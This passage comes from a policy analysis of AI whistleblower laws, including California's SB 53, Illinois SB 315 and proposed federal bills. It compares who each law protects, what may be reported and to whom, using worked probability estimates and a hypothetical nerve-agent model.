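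The immunity doesn't cover someone who reports a danger but no suspected violation of the law. Suppose an unreleased model gives expert help with making a virus more contagious. The developer plans to release the model, has told no lies and has followed its own safety framework. An engineer sends the test results to the Attorney General. She is not reporting a suspected violation, so the immunity doesn't protect her. If she is a covered employee under SB 53, the company may not retaliate, and a court would probably see a lawsuit over the report as retaliation. If she isn't, the company might be able to both fire and sue her.

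Legislators who want people to report dangers that break no law therefore need to protect them from trade secret claims as well as dismissal. The gap in protection should shrink over time, because a whistleblower needs only to suspect a violation, and each new AI safety rule makes it more likely that a dangerous act is also illegal.

Broad coverage could let more secrets out in these cases, but the people it adds often know fewer of them than the safety staff SB 53 already covers. For example, a safety tester may have pages of a model's answers about pathogens, while a finance manager knows what the tests cost. The main exception is research and infrastructure engineers, who know what a rival would most like to learn: how the company trains its models. A dishonest engineer could give that information to a competitor with or without a whistleblower law, and a law that protects only confidential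 reports to the government would not excuse doing so.

LawAI suggests that legislators who worry about leaks could protect only reports to a designated government office or hotline that can store sensitive information safely. That would reduce the risk without excluding anyone. Another of Gitau and colleagues' proposals would carry much more risk, because it would protect people who go public when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. A bank clerk with access to an unreleased model could easily misjudge whether one of those conditions applied, and nobody can retract a pathogen recipe once it is online. A law that covers more people therefore has to limit more carefully what they may publish.

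### Twelve people who see a danger

A simple calculation can illustrate how narrow coverage might make a report less likely. Suppose twelve people learn that a developer is about to release a model that gives expert help with making a nerve agent, and that the release would break no law. Two are safety staff, six are other employees and four are contractors. Each has a 10 percent chance of reporting the danger to the government if the law protects them and a 2 percent chance if it does not, and each decides independently. These percentages are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

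Each person's chance of staying silent is 0.90 with protection and 0.98 without it. Multiplying these chances across everyone gives the chance that nobody reports, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one report.

| Whom the law protects | Chance that nobody reports | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.98¹² = 0.78 | 22% |
| Safety staff only | 0.90² × 0.98¹⁰ = 0.66 | 34% |
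| All employees | 0.90⁸ × 0.98⁴ = 0.40 | 60% |
| Employees and contractors | 0.90¹² = 0.28 | 72% |

The broadest law also brings more mistaken reports. Suppose that for each real danger, 50 people outside the safety team wrongly believe they have found one, and they report at the same rates. On average, one of them reports if the law protects only safety staff, and five do if it protects everyone. The law that protects everyone also raises the chance that the government hears about the real danger by 38 percentage points, so it brings about ten extra mistaken reports for each additional danger that comes to light. If an official needs a week to check each one, that is less than three months' work, which seems worthwhile to learn about a nerve agent.

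But if 5,000 people wrongly suspected a danger for every real one, the same calculation would give about a thousand extra reports, or roughly 20 years of one official's time, which is more than a small office could handle. Broad coverage would swamp regulators only if the true number is closer to 5,000 than to 50, or if officials are very slow to recognise a bad report.

Busy officials might also miss a genuine warning. In this example, the broadest law would do worse than the narrowest only if the chance that officials act on a genuine warning fell by more than half. That could happen in an office already short of staff, though hiring a few more people would probably be better than protecting fewer whistleblowers.

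The result depends heavily on the other assumptions:

- **Who sees the danger.** If only the two safety staff know about it, the chance of a report is 19 percent under all three laws that protect them, and broad coverage adds only mistakes.
- **How much protection matters.** If it raises the chance that a person reports from 2 percent to only 4 percent, protecting everyone gives a 39 percent chance of at least one report, compared with 25 percent for safety staff alone.
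- **How willing safety staff are.** Suppose they report with a probability of 40 percent when protected, while everyone else reports with a probability of 3 percent when protected and 1 percent when not. The chance is then 67 percent under the narrow law and 73 percent under the broadest one.
- **Whether people decide independently.** Colleagues talk to each other, and each may expect someone else to speak up. In the extreme case where the same doubts hold everyone back at once, the chance is 10 percent whether the law protects two people or twelve.

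The case for broad coverage is therefore strongest when several people outside the safety team know about a danger and fear for their jobs. It is much weaker if only the safety staff know, or if they would nearly always report it.

### Anonymity in a small group

The calculation also leaves out that narrow coverage makes it harder to protect a whistleblower who wants to stay anonymous, because one person is easier to identify among two than among twelve.

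If only the two safety staff in the example can use the anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires, the company knows that one of them sent the message about the nerve agent. The March 2025 draft that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed would have opened the channel to all employees, leaving eight possible senders.

Broader coverage can also make it harder for the company to guess who sent a report to the government. Suppose the company learns that exactly one of the twelve has written to the Attorney General, and it knows how likely each of them was to do so. Under the narrow law, the chance that a particular safety tester sent the report is about 26 percent. If the law protected everyone equally, that chance would fall to one in twelve, or about 8 percent.

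People who expect their employer to identify them are less likely to report. If this fear made each safety tester half as likely to report, the chance of at least one report under the narrow law would fall from 34 to 26 percent. Protecting contractors can therefore also make safety researchers safer, because a reporter is harder to identify in a larger group.

A larger group doesn't help hide a whistleblower if her report gives her away, for example by including a test result that only she had. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study sought anonymity, and two of those four later lost it. The share among all whistleblowers is probably higher, since people who stay anonymous seldom become famous. If the company identifies and dismisses an anonymous whistleblower, she has to prove that it knew or suspected she had made the report.

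### Would a broad bill fail?

The most practical reason for SB 53's limits may be that a narrow law is better than a broad bill that never passes. SB 53's late amendments were part of a larger bargain. San Francisco Public Press reports that they also cut the maximum fine for catastrophic incidents from $10 million to $1 million and removed outside audits. The bill might have failed if Wiener had kept its protections for contractors and ordinary employees.

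There is little public evidence that this concession was necessary. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that another committee had approved the early draft by 13 votes to 0, and the bill became controversial only when Wiener added duties to publish safety information. Wiener's staff acknowledged talking with the trade group TechNet, and said that Anthropic, which later supported the law, had given "technical assistance". But the Senate would not release records of direct communications with Wiener's office, so outsiders can't tell which changes won votes.

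David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher who has advised California legislators, told the 2024 Senate hearing that technology lobbyists often ask at the last moment to change "shall" to "may" in a bill. If he is right, sponsors may face requests to weaken a bill even if it starts out modest.

Whistleblower protection seems to be one of the easier parts of AI regulation to agree on. LawAI said in 2025 that it had been less controversial than expected, even among people in the industry who usually oppose regulation, and that some prominent opponents of SB 1047 had approved of SB 53. At the time, SB 53 covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, a scope that LawAI called "close to ideal". LawAI thought the drafters had avoided controversy by strictly limiting which dangers people could report, rather than who could report them. Broad coverage also didn't stop the Senate from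 passing stronger protections for government contractors without objection in May 2026. The federal AI bill has not had a vote, but that is true of most bills in Congress, including many narrow ones.

Legislators can also pass a narrow law and widen it later. Congress did this with Sarbanes-Oxley, but it took eight years, and many whistleblowers lost their cases in the meantime. In November 2025, less than two months after SB 53 became law, Wiener said he had no plans to update it.

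## How should a law define the people it protects?

Legislators who widen a whistleblower law have to decide what connection to the developer a person needs in order to be protected. SB 53 bases protection on the person's duties. Other laws and proposals base it on whether the developer employs or pays the person, whether it has given them access under a written agreement, or whether they learned about the problem through their work. A law can combine several of these tests.

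To compare definitions, suppose a developer is about to release a model that gives expert help with making a nerve agent. Eight people know this: a safety researcher, an engineer who trains the model, a finance analyst, a data labeller employed by a supplier, a freelance red-teamer, a salaried researcher at a non-profit that tests the model for free, an engineer who left last month, and an outside board member.

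### Five definitions

A test based on job duties clearly protects the safety researcher. The training engineer's protection depends on how a court reads "responsible for", and the finance analyst has none. SB 53 protects only employees with certain duties, but a legislature could instead use duties to extend protection beyond employees. Ganz and Koch would protect all employees, third parties that help assess, manage or address critical risk, and those third parties' staff. This would cover the red-teamer and the non-profit's researcher, but not a bank that merely uses the model.

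An employment test is the easiest to apply, because the analyst can prove her status with a payslip. It protects the three current employees, and the engineer who left if the law mentions former staff. The red-teamer has to argue that she counts as an employee, and the labeller is not protected because their employer is not the AI developer.

A test based on paid work covers the red-teamer. It may also cover the board member, since American tax law treats an outside director's fees as self-employment income, but it is hard to predict whether a court would call her an independent contractor. The labeller has the same difficulty as before, because the supplier pays her. The non-profit's researcher gets access from the developer but no pay.

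An access test is designed for that researcher. It also covers the labeller if she ranks answers from an unreleased model. But on its own it might leave out the finance analyst, who may never have used the model and knows about it only from a budget meeting. Gitau and colleagues avoid this by keeping the existing list of employees and contractors and adding people with access.

The broadest test, which the EU Directive uses, is whether the person learned about the problem through work. All eight did. The difficulty is deciding how close the connection with work must be. If the analyst hears about the nerve agent from a colleague at lunch, she has probably learned about it through work. If she tells her husband at dinner, he probably hasn't, unless he works for the developer too.

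### Eight people under five laws

The table below shows whether each person would be protected from retaliation by the developer. Each cell gives two answers, first for a report that the developer is breaking the law and then for a report of a serious danger that breaks no law. "Unclear" means a court could plausibly decide either way.

The table covers cases in which the developer is large enough for SB 53 to apply, the danger meets SB 53's threshold, and the company has done nothing about it. Each person lives where the law applies, has good grounds for the report, and sends it to a government office that the law lists. The California column combines SB 53 with section 1102.5, and the New York column shows section 740. The amended bill is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with the changes Gitau and colleagues propose.

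| Person | California | New York | Federal bill | Amended bill | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | Yes / No |
| Training engineer | Yes / Unclear | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | Yes / No |
| Finance analyst | Yes / No | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | Yes / No |
| Supplier's data labeller | Unclear / No | Unclear / Unclear | Unclear / Unclear | Yes / Yes | Yes / No |
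| Freelance red-teamer | Unclear / Unclear | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | Yes / No |
| Unpaid evaluator's researcher | No / No | No / No | Unclear / Unclear | Yes / Yes | Yes / No |
| Former employee | Unclear / Unclear | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | Yes / No |
| Board member | No / No | Unclear / Unclear | Unclear / Unclear | Unclear / Unclear | Yes / No |

If the reported danger breaks no law, California clearly protects only the safety researcher. New York and the federal bill protect five of the eight for both kinds of report, and the amended bill protects seven.

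The EU Directive has the widest personal scope in the table, protecting all eight people, but one of the narrowest material scopes, because it covers only reports of breaches. This limit matters less in Europe than it would in most American states, because releasing the nerve-agent model without safeguards would probably breach the AI Act. An American legislature could protect all eight people for both kinds of report by combining the Directive's list of people with New York's standard of a substantial and specific danger.

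Whistleblower laws differ in which violations they cover. California and New York protect reports about violations of any state or federal law. The federal bill covers only federal violations connected with AI, so someone who reports a breach of SB 53 may have no federal protection, as Gitau and colleagues point out. They propose extending the bill to violations of state AI laws and to reports made to state regulators and attorneys general.

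### Whom the law forbids to retaliate

Covering the right people achieves little if the ban on retaliation doesn't bind the company that can hurt them. The labeller is clearly somebody's employee, so where her protection is unclear, the reason is mostly how the law defines an employer.

SB 53's special protection binds only frontier developers. An engineer at a start-up whose model used slightly less than 10^26 operations can't rely on it, even if the model is just as dangerous. Section 740 applies to ordinary employers in New York, whatever they make. The federal bill goes further and binds anyone in commerce who pays a covered individual for work. The EU Directive doesn't depend on computing power either, although the AI Act's rules on systemic risk do. METR gives the usual threshold for those rules as 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, and notes that the AI Office can exempt a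 model above it or include one below it.

The advocates' wider definition of "employer", which depends on influence rather than pay, would solve the labeller's problem, but the same proposal would make some retaliation a crime. An individual who knowingly and wilfully retaliated could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the whistleblower had reported a substantial and specific danger. A manager at a supplier could therefore face prison for dismissing a labeller at a customer's request. Prosecutors would have to prove an intent to retaliate, so an honest mistake shouldn't lead to a conviction. Still, a legislature that wanted the wider definition might find it easier to pass if the penalties were fines and not prison terms.

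### Illinois copied California's job test

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats SB 53's definition of a covered employee almost word for word and uses the same thresholds for frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, with approval from both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips in *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

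The job test matters much less in Illinois than in California. Illinois's general Whistleblower Act already protects any employee who warns a government agency about a substantial and specific danger, even if no law is broken. The finance analyst would therefore be protected in Illinois if she reported the nerve agent, while in California she would have to find a violation of law.

The general act also matters more because SB 315 gives covered employees few ways to enforce their special right. It creates no private right to sue, and its fines don't cover retaliation. A safety researcher fired for whistleblowing would probably sue under the general Whistleblower Act, just as a colleague in finance would. SB 315's confidentiality rules also contain a mistake. They exempt covered employees' reports from the state's freedom of information law if the reports were made under "Section 30", but the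 whistleblower rules are in section 20. A court would probably correct this, but an amendment would give employees more certainty.

SB 315 also adds a clause to the general act that bars any employer from retaliating against an employee for reporting a violation of SB 315 in good faith. Unlike New York's section 740, this clause doesn't require the violation to be the employer's own. A labeller in Chicago who reports a developer's false safety statement would therefore have a good claim against the supplier that employs her if it dismissed her for the report. METR points out that the clause doesn't specify who must receive the report either, so it may protect a disclosure to the press. It is hard to tell whether legislators intended this, because the section's general protections for reports of illegality and danger all list who may receive the reports, but an older clause about another state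 law doesn't.

From 2028, large developers in Illinois must also hire an independent auditor every year. METR describes the audit as a check on whether the company followed the required procedures, rather than on whether its models are safe. An auditor who finds a danger that breaks no law may therefore have no obvious place for it in the audit report. These auditors will be well-informed outsiders, but SB 315 doesn't give their staff the protection from the developer that the developer's own risk staff have. It also lets the developer impose confidentiality requirements on the auditor.

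### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Its whistleblower section protects employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. But the law firm DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), says the draft defines an "AI violation" only as a breach of federal law or regulations related to AI. If releasing the nerve-agent model broke no such law or regulation, the section would not protect any of the eight people for reporting it.

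The draft's main safety duties apply to frontier developers, with the heaviest falling on those with more than $500 million in revenue. But its whistleblower section would cover workers at any employer, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*. For example, a hospital accountant could use it to report that the hospital's AI system broke federal law.

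The federal safety duties would expire after three years, according to DLA Piper, but the whistleblower section would be permanent, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the draft's successor. If Congress let the duties lapse, employees could still report breaches of other federal laws, but the safety rules whose violations they had a right to report would no longer exist.

Large developers would have to hire "independent verification organisations", private auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office says these auditors would assess whether a developer follows its safety framework and whether the framework reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Illinois's auditors don't have to make the second judgement. The federal auditors would report to the Center, and DLA Piper says they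 would also have to refer cases of imminent catastrophic risk to the authorities.

That duty to report would give auditors some protection, but it falls on the organisation. If its directors ignored an employee's warning because they wanted to keep a client, she would have to report the problem herself. The whistleblower section should protect her from her own employer if she reported a federal violation. It would probably not protect her from the developer, since Sayidali and colleagues read the federal proposals as covering only the people a company pays. The draft also makes auditors immune from claims over losses caused by a model they have audited, but that wouldn't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one.

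### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists as H.R. 9925. It applies to any company in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, according to another *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. The new bill appears to omit the earlier draft's whistleblower section. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls that section the draft's best-thought-out provision and lists whistleblower protection among its complaints about the new bill.

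If Congress passed the bill without whistleblower protection, a training engineer who reported the nerve agent would have to rely on the laws in the table. In California, she would not know whether a court would consider her responsible for managing the risk.

### Would federal law replace state protection?

Congress can override state law, which lawyers call preemption, but the text of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act published by the U.S. Senate has no preemption clause. A whistleblower could therefore probably use it alongside California's or New York's laws, though it doesn't expressly preserve them. Ganz and Koch recommend stating that new protections add to existing ones, which would remove any doubt and have little downside.

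The Great American AI Act would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, says general labour and workplace protections would survive. These should include section 1102.5, section 740 and the Illinois Whistleblower Act, since they apply in every industry. SB 53's whistleblower rules apply only to frontier developers, and the document lists SB 53 among the laws Congress would turn into national standards.

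The draft could leave a California safety researcher worse off. She can now report the nerve agent even if the release is legal. If the draft displaced SB 53's whistleblower rules, she would have only section 1102.5 and the new federal section, and both require a violation of law. Trahan's office describes the draft as raising leading state whistleblower laws to national standards. It would often improve protection for freelance red-teamers, but displacing SB 53's rules would weaken California's protection for people who report lawful dangers. New York's employees and freelancers would keep their right to report such dangers because it comes from a general law.

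A worker could argue that SB 53's whistleblower rules regulate employment rather than model development and should therefore remain in force, and a court might agree. But people deciding whether to speak shouldn't need a lawsuit to find out whether the law protects them, and Congress could settle the question with one sentence in a statute.

The FRONTIER Act would override less state law. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that its preemption covers only transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, so SB 53's protection for warnings about dangers that break no law would probably survive. The Act would displace some state rules whose violations employees can now report, but under section 1102.5 they could report violations of the federal rules that replace them.

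### Limiting what people may report

A law can protect all eight people and still restrict what they may report, whom they may tell and how sure they must be. Laws most commonly restrict what people may report, and SB 53 sets a very strict limit, with a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

Such a limit spares the government many minor complaints, but it also excludes serious harm that happens in ways the law doesn't list. LawAI gives the example of a model that provides extremely effective guidance on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. SB 53 lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so such guidance probably doesn't count. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* describes a danger that builds up slowly, as chatbots encourage emotional attachment and contribute to psychotic episodes. An employee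 who warned about this would probably fall outside SB 53, although the federal bill should treat it as a substantial and specific danger to public health.

The federal bill protects reports of security lapses only if the AI system at risk is comparable to the state of the art. A security engineer who reports that thieves could steal last year's model may have to rely on another part of the bill, even if that model can still help someone make a weapon. The bill also excludes common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors, from its definition of an "artificial system". A company could argue that this exclusion covers a chatbot built into office software, but it might well lose because other parts of the definition of AI are broad.

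The bill's most awkward limit is that it protects reports of a danger that breaks no law only if the company has failed to respond appropriately. Gitau and colleagues object that no other federal whistleblower law has this condition and that the bill doesn't define an appropriate response. A company could hold one meeting about the nerve agent, change nothing and claim that it had responded. The condition has a reasonable purpose, since there is little point in reporting a danger that the developer is already fixing. A rule requiring people to tell the company first, except in emergencies, would serve most of that purpose without making them prove that the response was inadequate.

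### Requiring good grounds

A reasonable-belief standard works well with broad coverage because what counts as reasonable depends on the person's expertise. A safety researcher would need to understand the test results, while a finance analyst could rely on what the test team said in a meeting.

This standard discourages people who have seen only part of the evidence from reporting, and the labeller usually sees less than anyone. Even if she is right about the nerve agent, she may worry that a judge will later call her belief unreasonable. Illinois's general act asks only for a "good faith belief", which should reassure her, but it may also protect people who sincerely believe far-fetched theories. Officials would then face more weak reports, and employers more weak lawsuits.

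Ganz and Koch would protect people regardless of their motives. This fits a reasonable-belief standard, because a resentful engineer can still have excellent evidence. If the law tested motives, the company could focus the trial on the engineer's work record instead of that evidence.

### Protecting reports to the government but not publication

SB 53 and the federal bill protect reports to officials and to certain people inside the company, but not to newspapers. This limit matters more as a law covers more people. If a labeller wrongly thinks that an answer about nerve agents is harmless enough to publish, a confidentiality rule could prevent a disaster. A mistaken report to the Attorney General mostly just wastes time.

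How much harm this limit does depends on how well the government handles reports. If the Attorney General's office loses the red-teamer's email or has nobody who understands it, she can't safely tell the public. Protecting only reports to a single designated office, as LawAI suggests, would expose secrets to fewer people but would also let one slow or politically compromised office block every warning. The federal bill includes Congress among the recipients, which gives her another place to report.

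The advocates disagree about whether to protect public disclosure. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting it as a last resort or in an emergency. In a guide also dated July 2026, Ganz and Koch, who co-wrote that proposal with two others, advised against protecting it because doing so would be unprecedented in the United States. The EU Directive does protect it under similar conditions. A cautious American law could allow people to reveal that a danger exists after officials have ignored it, while still forbidding them to publish instructions for creating it.

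People also need to know that a confidentiality agreement doesn't stop them from going to the government. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 GAO report that found sweeping agreements deter people even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they are. This is likely to be worse for freelancers, who may have no compliance department to ask. The federal bill prevents a company from using such an agreement to take away a whistleblower's rights, but it doesn't forbid the company from writing one.

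Under securities law, SEC Rule 21F-17 makes it illegal to impede someone from contacting the SEC, including through a confidentiality agreement, even if the agreement silenced no one. The SEC brought a record number of cases under this rule in fiscal year 2024, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty. Gitau and colleagues would add a similar rule to the AI bill. A developer could still forbid a red-teamer from publishing test results, but the contract would have to make clear that she may send them to the authorities.

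### Different channels for different people

A legislature could also let some groups report to more people than others. Employees and freelancers might choose between managers, regulators and Congress. An evaluator might have to report to the developer's board before going to a designated government office, and a bank with access to an unreleased model might be allowed to report only to that office. This would reduce the risk of leaks from groups that have less reason to know the developer's secrets or less experience in protecting them.

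A labeller who works for a supplier needs another channel for reporting, because the federal bill may not protect her if she goes straight to the developer's safety team. Illinois's general whistleblower act partly addresses this by protecting a report to a supervisor at an organisation that has a contract with the employer, if that supervisor makes the employer aware of it. An AI law could protect reports made directly to the developer, without requiring anyone to tell the supplier.

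Separate channels can leave people unsure where to report. A red-teamer may not know whether she legally counts as an employee, a contractor or an evaluator, and if each group has its own list of recipients, she could lose her protection by using the wrong list. The more groups a law covers, the more often this will happen. Legislators could reduce the risk by protecting anyone who reports in good faith to any office on the law's lists, and by requiring that office to pass the report to the right one. They would have less control over which officials see sensitive information, but all of those officials would already be authorized to receive it.
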